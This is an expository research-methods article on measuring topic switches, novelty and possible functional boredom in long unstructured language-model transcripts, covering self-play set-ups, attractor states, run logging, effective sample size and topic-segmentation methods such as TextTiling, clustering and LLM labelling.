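# Measuring Topic Switching and Novelty in Long Unstructured Language Model Transcripts

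## Boredom as something a transcript could show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People mostly use one to answer a question or do a task, and the exchange ends when that is done. But researchers can also leave a model running with no task or set topic. It may write alone or converse with a second copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. The result is an unstructured transcript, and a run is one complete transcript produced under fixed settings. Some runs jump between subjects, while others stay on one subject, drift gradually, or repeat one sentence until somebody stops the program.

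Researchers can count how often the subject of a transcript changes and measure how much of each passage is new. It is harder to say whether any pattern in these measurements would justify calling a model bored in a functional sense, meaning that something in the model plays the role that boredom plays in people. That question is about behaviour and its causes, and answering it would not settle whether models feel anything.

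### How a model produces a long text

Models process text in chunks called tokens. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are usually several. At each step, the model takes the text so far as input and scores every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The model's input therefore includes its own output from the second generated token on, and a few thousand tokens into a run without a human, the input is almost entirely that output.

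Temperature, a number T that the user sets, controls how scores become probabilities. If token i has the score s(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take just two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a 73% chance. At T = 0.5 it has 88%, and at T = 2 only 62%. A high temperature lets unlikely words through more often, and an unlikely word is one way for a text to change subject, with no boredom involved.

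A turn is one complete reply. In self-play, the two copies alternate turns, and each copy's reply becomes part of the other's input. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it produces the next token, and its size is limited. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed during a run, so anything the model has "learned" since the run began is only in the context window. In a long run, the earliest passages may drop out of the window. If the model then returns to a subject from those passages, nothing in its input marks the subject as old.

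Researchers compare passages by meaning using a separate network that turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, turned every reply in their model-to-model debates into a list of 384 numbers. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. An embedding reflects both what a passage is about and how it is written. When Ko and Geiping subtracted each debate topic's average embedding from all the replies on that topic, late replies from different models still tended to occupy different regions. A jump in cosine distance can therefore mean a new subject or only a new style.

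### What boredom does

Psychologists have several rival theories of boredom. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood et al., 2012) defines it as the aversive experience of "wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". It explains boredom as a failure of attention, in which the person cannot focus on what the activity requires, dwells on that fact, and blames the surroundings. Only the failure to focus could show plainly in a transcript, because the dwelling and the blaming are part of the person's experience.

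In *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, Westgate and Wilson (2018) explain boredom in terms of meaning as well as attention. In their theory, people get bored when an activity is too easy or too hard for their mental resources, or when it doesn't match their goals. Either mismatch is enough on its own. They count having no valued goals as a deficit of meaning, so the theory, applied literally to a language model with no task and no goals of its own, would make a run boring from its first token. This is a reason to be careful about applying the whole theory to language models.

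The account of boredom that transfers most easily to transcripts is about its function. In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) argue that feelings about a goal fade with time, whether the person has reached it or failed, and that boredom is the signal to drop that goal and look for another. The new goal can be unpleasant, as in their example of a driver in slow traffic who ends up staring at a gruesome accident. They also distinguish boredom from apathy, which involves dissatisfaction too but doesn't lead a person to look for something else to do.

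Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, turned a similar idea into an algorithm for a simulated agent. The agent has two predictors. A forward model, P, predicts the next state of the world from the present state and the agent's action. A meta-model, Q, has to predict the next state without information about the action. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

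D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) log [ P(s′ | a, s) / Q(s′ | s) ],

where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. It measures how much extra surprise results from predicting with Q when P is right. Training Q shrinks the gap, and Yu and colleagues identify this shrinking with boredom: an outcome that Q already predicts has lost its value. The agent's reward is the gap before a round of training minus the gap after it.

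Their example is a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog (Q) learns where throws tend to go, and the child has to invent new throws to keep the game interesting. As a made-up case, suppose the child always throws left and the dog at first gives "left" a probability of 0.5. The gap between the dog's prediction and the actual throws is then 1 bit. Practice raises the probability to 0.8, which cuts the gap to 0.32 bits, and the reward is the difference, 0.68. Raising the probability to 0.9 adds a reward of only 0.17, and raising it again to 0.95 adds 0.08. Repeating the same throw brings less reward each time, so an agent that seeks reward has to throw somewhere else.

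Yu and colleagues argue that without this devaluation, a curious agent keeps treating the same outcomes as new and fixates on a few of them. They tested variants of the agent in a simulated landscape with no outside reward, running each variant 128 times. The boredom-driven agents built more accurate forward models than agents rewarded for improving their own predictions. Agents that moved at random explored, but the landscape's central pull captured them. Yu and colleagues also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that an agent with nothing left to learn could stop acting to save energy. That possibility is harder to set aside for transcripts, because a model that gives shorter and emptier replies might be doing something similar.

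The analogy with a language model is also imperfect, because Q learns by changing its parameters, and a language model's parameters don't change during a run. A model could discount information as old only because it is already in the context window. Whether any model does this would have to be tested.

The part of boredom that carries over to transcripts is disengagement, which means leaving an activity, or putting less into it, because it has stopped yielding anything new. This definition leaves out feeling and most of what psychologists mean by meaning. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, would object to leaving out meaning. They point out that regular family meals are familiar without being boring, and that people get bored in novel situations they can't make sense of. They argue that pure unpredictability bores people much as monotony does, because neither gives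 them anything to learn. So "new" in the definition has to mean new and informative. Yu's formula already meets this requirement. If an outcome is random whatever the agent does, knowing the action doesn't help to predict it, and the reward is zero once Q has learned the odds. A stream of random words would score as very novel on a crude measure, but it would give no reason to stay engaged.

### One word, two opposite readings

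The functional accounts predict that a bored agent leaves. Informal writing about language models has attached the word to leaving and to staying.

In an October 2024 post reproduced by Windows Central, Anthropic said its model Claude had taken a break from a coding demonstration to look at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. Futurism joked that a human employee who did this would have "a terminal case of being bored on the job", treating a change of topic as the sign of boredom. Kellogg's *Does AI Get Bored?* links boredom to repetition instead. Kellogg gave models ten imaginary hours with nothing to do and found long series of nearly identical messages, a state the essay calls "collapse" and says is like boredom. Two deliberate caricatures in the essay disagree about what collapse is. "The Cyborgist" claims it is what boredom looks like in a language model and compares it to a child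 asking "are we there yet?" on a long drive, while "the Mechanist" answers that the model is only producing the most likely token. Kellogg ends up undecided.

Suppose a researcher computes a switch rate, such as the number of topic changes per hundred turns. A high rate suggests boredom on the Yellowstone reading, while a low rate suggests it on the collapse reading. If both readings are accepted, any result can be taken to confirm that models get bored, so the switch rate is not evidence that they do.

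The psychology favours the Yellowstone reading, but not decisively. Repetition makes people bored, so it is more clearly a cause of boredom than a symptom. Still, a bored person can go on repeating. Eastwood and colleagues include being unable to engage in satisfying activity in their definition of boredom, and Danckert and Elpidorou note that people prone to boredom often recognise the call to act but fail to act on it. To say the same of a model, we would need some sign that it tried to leave the repetition and failed. Repeated text alone doesn't show this, since it fits apathy just as well and also fits a program that has nothing like boredom.

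Frequent topic switching is also weak evidence of boredom. Elpidorou (2014) argues in *The bright side of boredom* that changing activities relieves boredom only if the new activity is satisfying. When a model drops every subject after one turn, including subjects it has barely begun to discuss, the pattern looks more like the effect of a high sampling temperature than of having exhausted a subject.

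### Four processes that can look alike

A topic segment is a stretch of consecutive turns or passages about one subject, and a topic switch is the boundary between two segments. At least four processes can shape the segments in a run. In the invented examples below, each line stands for one passage.

In disengagement, the run leaves a subject, or puts less into it, because the subject has stopped yielding anything new:

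> That makes five proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and the last two were the same proof.
>
> I'll switch to limpets. Each one returns to its own scar on the rock.

A model can write that a subject is exhausted because such sentences often come before a change of subject in human prose, so the wording of the first line is not reliable evidence of the cause.

Drift is gradual change of subject through small steps that don't depend on the present topic being exhausted:

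> The lighthouse keeper trimmed the wick with a pair of Sheffield scissors.
>
> Sheffield's rivers turned the grinding wheels for most of the town's cutlers.

The run moves away from the lighthouse even though nothing is wrong with it as a topic. Each passage picks up an undeveloped detail from the one before, and after twenty passages the run is far from where it started. A researcher who compares only the beginning with the end sees a change of subject as complete as the jump from primes to limpets.

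An attractor state is a narrow region of content or style in which runs of a model repeatedly settle. Because the definition mentions runs in the plural, the two lines here come late in two different runs, one that opened on beekeeping and one that opened on tax law:

> And perhaps the hive is only attention, resting in its own quiet.
>
> And perhaps the ledger, too, is only attention, at rest.

Ko and Geiping found that twenty-turn debates between copies of the same model began in a shared region of the embedding space and then separated, each moving toward an area typical of its model. The pattern held when they replaced the debating roles with neutral ones, and when they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar places. One of their statistics deserves less weight. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the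 nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the squared distance includes the model's own spread, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

A loop is verbatim or near-verbatim repetition of earlier output:

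> The kettle has boiled. Shall I describe the kitchen?
>
> The kettle has boiled. Shall I describe the kitchen?

Loops can be longer than one passage. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which a model repeatedly paraphrases a text until it alternates between two versions. Neighbouring passages then always differ, even though the model produces nothing new.

The processes can also combine, since a run may drift into an attractor state, settle there, and then start to loop. An observer could call the drop in novelty at that point boredom in Kellogg's sense, or call a sudden exit from the loop boredom in Futurism's sense.

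### Evidence about causes

Disengagement is defined partly by its cause, which a curve can't show. Suppose one model leaves each subject when it runs out of things to say, which takes ten turns on average. A second model has a one-in-ten chance of leaving at every turn, however much is left to say. Both average ten turns per topic, but only the first would stay longer if given fresh material on the same subject.

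A falling novelty curve could have causes other than boredom. The subject may be running out, or the context window may be filling with the model's own phrases, each of which makes its own repetition more likely. Habit is another possible cause, since *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports tendencies that differ between models and stay stable across runs. An instruction can also make a model appear bored. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to be a "bored assistant", with a flat tone, minimal replies and little curiosity. A transcript written under that prompt might score as disengaged on every measure because of the prompt itself.

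In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether tedium affects how much work models choose to do. They offered 20 models two versions of the same job, one exactly twice as long as the other, and made the models carry out the version they picked. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. At matched output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, so a general preference for short answers can't explain the result. The gap between tedious and creative jobs grew with the models' capability, clearly among nine models that always reason before answering (r = 0.83) and less certainly among nine that don't (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

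The effect of task type on the models' choices is better evidence of something boredom-like than any switch rate. But the models chose before they began to work, so the experiment doesn't show whether they disengage from a subject as they continue with it. Wang and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

Researchers can also look for causes of topic switching inside the network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model needs some representation of boredom to write about a bored character, so finding one would not show that it controls when the model changes subject. Researchers could test this by strengthening or weakening the representation mid-run and checking whether the timing of topic switches changes.

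## Collecting transcripts without a task

A language model produces output only when software sends it input, so even a run without a task needs a supply of messages. Researchers mostly supply these by sending one model replies with almost no content, connecting two copies of a model, or feeding a model's own notes back to it in a loop. Each method adds something to the transcript that an observer could mistake for the model's own habit.

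### One model and an almost empty reply

Kellogg's September 2025 test, which gave models ten imaginary hours, is an informal example. Kellogg set a token budget (100,000 tokens for GPT-5) and treated the share of the budget used as the share of time passed. After 30,000 tokens, GPT-5 received only a message that 7 hours and 0 minutes remained. In some versions, the model could also draw pictures, search the web, or jump forwards and backwards in the imaginary time.

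Kellogg sorted the results by eye. Besides the repetition it calls collapse, the essay describes "meditation", in which a model writes very long analytical or creative turns, usually about the time itself. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spent more than five pages converting "9 hours and 36 minutes" into minutes. "Breakout" is the move from collapse into meditation. Only GPT-5 had entire conversations without collapse. In one of them it invented a programming language, wrote a five-part story and practised memory exercises, often changing activity in the middle of a message. That run would have a high count of topic switches, but GPT-5 was following its own plan, so the switches don't show that it had run out of things to do in any of the activities.

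Kellogg suspects that training models to act as agents helps them break out of repetition. The essay doesn't give the number of runs per model or a rule for what counts as a near-copy, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

The countdown messages are about time, which also shapes what the models write. Kimi K2, for example, drew clock faces and wrote poems about ticking clocks. The token budget also gives terse models many more chances to repeat themselves. A model that writes 200 tokens per turn will receive about 500 countdown messages before it uses up 100,000 tokens, while one that writes 5,000 tokens per turn will receive about 20.

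Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the testing report published with the model, describes conversations in which the user wrote only "hi" every turn. For about seven turns the model remarked on the pattern and seemed confused by it. Then it started a diversion, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

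This is close to what disengagement should look like, since the model puts less and less into an activity it has kept up for a long time. But the replies may also get shorter because the story is ending. In one conversation, the model held a "Transcendence" ceremony at turn 49 and then wrote shorter, quieter entries, as a writer might in an epilogue. Anthropic describes the arc in words but doesn't plot reply length, so it's hard to tell whether the replies shrank because of the climax or would have shrunk anyway.

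### Two copies in conversation

Self-play removes the empty messages, but the two copies of the model have the same tendencies, which can grow stronger as they reply to each other.

The best-known results come from the system card for the Claude 4 models (May 2025). Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or replies made of blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Opus 4 also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, so an open-ended prompt isn't necessary.

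Anthropic also ran a version in which either copy could end the conversation, and the copies did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase, the emoji and the silence. The most striking part of the 30-turn transcripts therefore came after the copies would probably have ended the conversation, so a researcher who has only those transcripts is studying what Opus 4 writes when it can't stop.

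The Mythos Preview card repeats the exercise across several Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Topics and endings both changed between generations:

- Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.
- The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward.
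- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57%).
- In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up discussing, coherently but in circles, why they couldn't finish.

The fall from 72% to under 5% probably overstates the change. Anthropic puts half of Mythos Preview's conversations under "uncertainty", and the uncertainty is about the model's own experience. The most common opening is a question to the other copy about what its experience is like right now. Another coder could reasonably have filed many of these conversations under consciousness.

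Mythos Preview's transcripts end with the two copies repeatedly saying goodbye. In one, a copy promises to let the other have the last word, but they keep exchanging emoji and farewells. These endings look like failed attempts to leave, which would suggest boredom in a way that repetition alone doesn't. However, the software prompts the copies for another reply every time, and a polite reply to a goodbye is another goodbye. Two copies with no inclination to leave could therefore produce the same transcript just from a habit of answering farewells.

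Models from other developers reach different end states. In 30-turn self-play conversations started from five open-ended prompts, GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and repeatedly revise them, while Grok 4.1 Fast ended in strings of grandiose invented words. Two versions of OLMo, a family of open models, had no single end state. Five prompts per model are enough to show that end states differ, but too few to estimate how often each one occurs.

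Anthropic's later system cards rely less on this kind of evidence. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) nor its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists a section on self-interactions. Their listed welfare sections cover interviews, preferences, and the emotional tone of the model's output in training and use.

### An agent that writes notes to itself

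A program can also restart one model repeatedly and give it its own notes each time. Stefan Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), with six models, three runs per model and ten cycles per run. The model could store memories across cycles and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. At the start of each new cycle, the model also received its final text from the previous one as a private note.

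Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In one o3 run, for example, the model began with ant colonies, moved on to a new ant-inspired algorithm, and finished by looking for bugs in a simulation it could not run. In four runs, the model experimented on itself, such as by predicting its next action and checking the prediction. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy, and Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

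Several features of the set-up encourage change or continuity:

- The system prompt describes the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and tells it that it must choose what to explore. A run that moves on to new subjects may simply be following instructions.
- The software compares the model's reflections from different cycles and warns the model when their cosine similarity passes 70%, with a higher warning level at 80%. The model is free to ignore the warning.
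- The notes between cycles follow a template for reflecting and planning, which makes it easier to carry one project through all ten cycles.

Szeider says the similarity warnings rarely appeared in runs this short, so they can't explain much of the result. They would matter far more in longer runs, where a warning would arrive just as the model began to repeat itself. If the model then changed the subject, it could be following the warning rather than disengaging. Anyone who reuses this design to study boredom should switch the warnings off in all the runs, or at least in half of them.

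The operator can also influence topic changes. In one Opus 4.1 run, the model connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems with its own nature, the operator challenged the connection, and the model turned to scientific theories instead. Without the operator's message in the record, this would look like a spontaneous topic switch. Claude Sonnet 4 messaged the operator an average of 8.3 times per run and o3 only 0.7 times, so outside influence differed greatly between models.

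Szeider also ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which leaves little randomness in the sampling. Agreement between three runs of one model is therefore less surprising than it would be at ordinary settings, though Grok 4's runs differed even at temperature 0.

Transcripts can also come from base models or groups of agents. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, needs no partner because it continues its own text. This removes an assistant's conversational habits, but base models also write an end-of-document marker when a text seems finished, and forcing them past it is itself an intervention. Groups of agents supply more new material than a pair does, but one agent can drop a subject only because another has interrupted it.

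A study of boredom is stronger if it uses at least two of these arrangements with the same model. If a pattern appears under a countdown but not in self-play, the countdown is the more likely cause.

### How long a run should be

Turns are a poor measure of length because a turn can be one emoji or five pages. Generated tokens are a better measure, though the number of turns is also worth recording. But a token budget alone fails when replies become very short. If each reply is down to two tokens and 20,000 tokens of the budget remain, the run needs another 10,000 turns to finish. The practical solution is to set both a token budget and a cap on turns, stop at whichever is reached first, and record which one it was.

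The limits have to be high enough to include the late phases. Mythos Preview's "hi" conversations built up over 50 to 100 turns before the replies shrank, so a 30-turn record would have shown only the confusion and the early part of the story. A pilot of a few very long runs will show roughly when a model settles, and the main runs can then last about twice that long. For a chat model, 50,000 generated tokens and 300 turns are reasonable starting limits.

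### What to log

Most of what a later analysis needs is cheap to save during the run and impossible to recover afterwards.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, exact model version, sampling settings and random seed | Small differences between runs may come from these alone |
| Every message from a person or the software, in its place | An objection or a similarity warning can cause a topic switch |
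| Probability of each chosen token and of its main rivals | Next-token entropy depends on them |
| Why each reply stopped | A reply cut off at the length cap looks like one the model chose to end |
| Which earlier text the model could still see | A forgotten subject can come back as if it were new |
| Hidden reasoning, or at least its length | The model may plan a switch there before the reader sees it |
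| Raw text, including blank replies | Some models end a conversation in blank space, which cleaning scripts delete |

Token probabilities are the hardest item to get. Many commercial services return them for only a few candidate tokens, or not at all, so researchers who need entropy usually have to run a model with downloadable weights. They should also record whether the probabilities were computed before or after the temperature adjustment, since this changes the entropy for the same text.

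Hidden reasoning is the text that some models write before their visible answer. In self-play, the other copy of the model doesn't normally see this text, and the copy that wrote it may not see it again on the next turn. If the service returns only a summary of the reasoning, the log should label it as a summary.

### Refusals and early endings

When told to do as they like, some models ask what the user would like. Kellogg found this preoccupation with the user to be by far the most common behaviour. A few models searched the web for what to do when bored, to find suggestions for the user. A script that looked for the word "bored" would wrongly count those runs as evidence of boredom.

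All runs should stay in the count, including refusals and very short conversations, with separate labels for a refusal, an offer of help, an ending the model chose, and an ending the software imposed. Discarding the short runs and sampling again until there are enough long ones distorts the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs end early with a farewell and the other 60 continue until they loop. Discarding the short runs would raise the measured looping rate from 60% to 100% and remove every run in which the model ended the conversation. Only technical failures, such as a dropped connection, justify a replacement run, and the report should say how many there were.

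Researchers can analyse a model's choice to end a run as an event, but a run stopped by the software shows only that the model had not left by then. Treating the two alike would make models seem to leave whenever the budget ran out.

It is also worth giving the model a way to end the conversation in half the runs, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A model that can't leave has to change the subject, write less or talk about leaving, which are all harder to interpret than an exit. An early exit doesn't prove disengagement, since two polite speakers with nothing particular to discuss often wrap up after a few turns. Exits would be better evidence of disengagement if the model stayed longer in conversations that had more to offer.

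### Why to count runs and not turns

A hundred turns from one run are not a hundred independent observations, because each turn is written in response to the ones before it. A run that finds its way into poetry early will contain a lot of poetry. The usual correction for this is

n_eff = R·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where R is the number of runs, m the number of turns in each, and ρ the average correlation between two turns of the same run. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent turns that would carry as much information.

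Suppose two models each have 20 runs of 100 turns. The first switches topic on 10% of turns and the second on 13%. If all 2,000 turns per model were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors, and most journals would accept it as real. But if ρ is 0.2, the denominator becomes 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so each model has the equivalent of 96 independent turns. The difference is then about 0.65 of a standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

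Lengthening each run to 200 turns raises n_eff only from 96 to 98, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 192. The formula treats all pairs of turns in a run alike, although neighbouring turns usually resemble each other more than distant ones. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to compute one number per run, such as its switch rate, and compare the two sets of 20 numbers.

A single run can distort a total, as it did in Anthropic's emoji counts for Opus 4. Across 200 transcripts, the spiral emoji appeared an average of 15.0 times per transcript, or about 3,000 times in all. One transcript contained 2,725 of them, roughly nine-tenths of the total, while more than four-fifths of the transcripts had none.

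The number of runs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If half of a model's runs end in a loop, 20 runs give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and 200 runs give about 7. Twenty runs per condition are enough for a pilot or for detecting a large effect, but comparing the shares of several end states takes closer to 200. Three runs show very little, because even if only 37% of Opus 4.1's runs tended towards philosophy, all three runs in a sample would do so about one time in twenty.

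Runs that share an opening prompt may also resemble each other, so it helps to use several wordings across the runs and record which wording each run used. The two copies in a self-play conversation count as one run, because each receives all of the other's output as input.

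## Marking topic switches and computing switch rates

A saved run is a sequence of turns with no markers for where one topic ends and the next begins. A person or program has to mark those boundaries before anyone can compute a switch rate, and the rate depends heavily on how finely they divide the transcript.

### Choosing the grain

Suppose a model spends five turns on tides and the next five on rivers. The run contains one switch if the topics are labeled "tides" and "rivers", but none if the whole run is labeled "water", and both labelings are correct. Coen (2025) argues in *When F1 Fails* that topic boundaries exist only relative to a chosen level of detail, so they aren't properties of the conversation itself.

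When people mark topic changes without instructions about the level of detail, they choose different levels. In *Multi-Paragraph Segmentation of Expository Text*, Hearst asked seven readers to mark where the topic changed in magazine articles. In a 21-paragraph article about life in space, six readers marked a boundary after paragraph 2, but they agreed less near the end. Three marked boundaries after both paragraphs 16 and 18, two after 18 only, and two after 17 only.

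A written coding guide can settle such questions before anyone labels the main runs. *Def-DTS* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) sorts each utterance by whether it comments on what came before, answers it, develops the topic into a similar sub-topic, introduces a related but different topic, or changes the topic completely. Only the last two count as switches. Two careful annotators could still disagree about a move from tides to rivers, since rivers might be a similar sub-topic or a related but different one.

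A firmer test is to give each passage the title of the encyclopaedia article that would cover it, and to mark a switch when the title has to change. Tides and rivers would have separate articles, so that move is a switch. Spring tides and neap tides would share one. The guide also needs rules for several awkward cases:

- A single turn may cover several subjects, as some of GPT-5's did in Kellogg's test, so long turns need splitting into passages of, say, 200 tokens.
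- A passage about tides may mention a river in passing. This doesn't count as a switch unless the next passage takes up the river.
- A model that moves from prose about tides to a poem about tides has kept its topic.
- Farewells, strings of emoji and blank replies have no subject. They can share a "no topic" label, so that analysts can report results with and without them.
- When an old topic comes back, it gets its old label.

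It also helps to label some runs twice, once with broad topics such as "water" and once with narrower ones such as "tides". If one model switches more often than another under both sets of labels, the breadth of the topics is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Comparing neighbouring blocks

Hearst's TextTiling algorithm puts boundaries where the vocabulary changes. Its input is plain text, and it needs no training:

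1. Divide the text into sequences of 20 words and ignore very common words.
2. At each gap between sequences, compare the six sequences before it with the six after it. The score is the cosine between their word counts, which is 0 when they share no words.
3. Smooth the scores by averaging each one with its neighbours.
4. From each gap, climb to the nearest peak in similarity on either side, and add the heights of the two climbs. The total is the gap's depth score.
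5. Put a boundary wherever the depth score exceeds the average for that text minus half a standard deviation, leaving at least three sequences between boundaries.

If similarity falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and then recovers to 0.5, the depth score at the bottom is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The block size affects the result. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) notes that small windows break a text into fragments and large ones miss subtle shifts. Hearst's usual blocks hold 120 words, so a ten-word reply on a new subject would barely change the score.

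The cutoff is a bigger problem for measuring switch rates. If a text's depth scores vary, its deepest valley is deeper than its average, so at least one gap will pass the cutoff, even in a run that is only about tides. That is acceptable for dividing one article into sections. To compare runs, researchers should choose a fixed cutoff using pilot transcripts and apply it to every run.

Hearst tested TextTiling on 13 articles, counting a boundary as true if at least three of the seven readers had marked it. TextTiling's precision, the share of its boundaries that were true, was 66%. Its recall, the share of true boundaries that it found, was 61%. Random boundaries had 43% precision and 42% recall, while individual readers averaged 81% and 71%. Many of TextTiling's mistakes were off by only one paragraph.

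Word overlap is less informative in dialogue, because turns are short and speakers often refer to things without naming them. *Improving Unsupervised Dialogue Topic Segmentation with Utterance-Pair Coherence Scoring* (2021) keeps TextTiling's depth scores and cutoff, but replaces word overlap with a trained model's estimate of how related two neighbouring utterances are. Lee and colleagues compared both methods on TIAGE, a collection of casual chats with marked topic shifts. The coherence model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.427, while TextTiling scored 0.204, slightly worse than random boundaries at 0.237.

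Coen reports an F1 of 0.434 for TextTiling on the same collection, more than twice the other study's figure. The two studies prepared the data and set up the algorithm separately, so a published accuracy figure may not hold for someone else's version of TextTiling. Coen also found that TextTiling placed 1.84 times as many boundaries as the annotators on TIAGE, so a switch rate computed from its output would be too high by the same factor.

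Researchers can replace word counts with embeddings so that a paraphrase no longer looks like a new topic. But the choice of representation can reverse a finding. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 remarks by human project managers with replies that a Llama model wrote to the same preceding turns. The human remarks were farther from what came before when measured by embeddings, but the Llama replies were farther when measured by a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics. Weighted word counts showed no difference.

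Word-based methods are especially likely to mistake a change of style for a new topic. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which a user asks for the same message in a new tone, and found that the wording changed while the meaning stayed similar. Gradual drift can cause the opposite error, a missed change of topic. If each passage resembles the one before, similarity never dips, so no boundary is marked even when a run moves from a lighthouse to the cutlers of Sheffield.

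### Clustering passages into topics

The clustering method turns each passage into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and treats each cluster as a topic. A switch occurs wherever the cluster label changes from one passage to the next. Because labels can recur, this method can identify a return to an earlier topic, which TextTiling can't do because it produces boundaries without labels.

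The number of clusters determines how small a topic change the method can detect. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used BERTopic, a package for this kind of clustering, to sort 25,974 TikTok comments into 22 topics. Tides and rivers might well fall into the same cluster when there are only 22, but probably not when there are 500.

Khan and colleagues tested how their topic-model result varied with the number of topics. The effect size fell from 0.715 with 5 topics to 0.445 with 30. Refitting the model with the same 15 topics gave 0.598, compared with 0.703 in the main analysis. The effect was always in the same direction, but its size is hard to interpret without results from a range of settings. A switch rate computed from clustering also needs to be checked across different numbers of clusters and repeated fits.

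Researchers should fit the clusters to all the runs together. If each run gets its own clusters, the program will divide a run that is entirely about tides into kinds of tide, and a run about tides, music and tax law into those three subjects. The two runs could then have the same switch rate even though only one changed subject.

A single mislabeled passage in the middle of a topic adds two false switches, one away from the topic and one back. Three such mistakes in a 100-turn run about a single subject would produce six false switches. Ignoring any topic that lasts only one passage removes these errors, but it also removes real topics that the model dropped after one passage.

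### Labelling with a language model

A language model can label boundaries by following the coding guide. In Lee and colleagues' method, GPT-4o summarises up to two turns before each utterance and up to three after it. It then chooses one of the five labels, which determines whether the utterance begins a new topic. They compared this with older methods and with a plain prompt on three collections:

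| Method | Casual chats (TIAGE) | Dialogues about documents (SuperDialseg) | Unrelated dialogues joined together (Dialseg711) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 0.237 | 0.266 | 0.204 |
| TextTiling | 0.204 | 0.388 | 0.245 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled dialogues | 0.572 | 0.784 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.185 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o, structured prompt | 0.699 | 0.686 | 0.979 |

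The figures are F1 scores. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o did worse than randomly placed boundaries on all three collections, so a capable model isn't enough without a good labelling procedure.

The near-perfect score on Dialseg711 is weak evidence of accuracy on unstructured transcripts. Dialseg711 joins separate dialogues, such as a restaurant booking and a weather query, so its topic boundaries are obvious. In an unstructured transcript, a model may change subject over several turns. TIAGE is closer to that case, but its dialogues average fewer than 16 utterances. Coen knew of no public collection of long, open-ended conversations between people and AI systems with topic boundaries marked turn by turn. A study of 300-turn runs therefore has to measure the accuracy of its labels on its own transcripts.

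Long transcripts also cause practical problems. *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents* (2026) compared methods on long recordings, and could score Lee and colleagues' method only where the model finished within its output limit. Researchers can divide a long run into overlapping sections and give the labelling model a list of the topics so far, so that it can recognise returns to earlier ones. *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation* also merges boundaries that are at most two sentences apart. This removes duplicates, but in a study of topic switching it could also erase a series of rapid switches.

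The prompt can also affect the measured dwell times. *CIG* (2026), a study of information gain in group deliberation, prompted a model to divide discussions into segments of several hundred words and no more than 20 turns. If a boredom study used that prompt, its dwell times would partly reflect those limits. *CIG* also ran the labeller five times and combined the results by voting. Each boundary got one vote at its exact position and half a vote at the positions on either side. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

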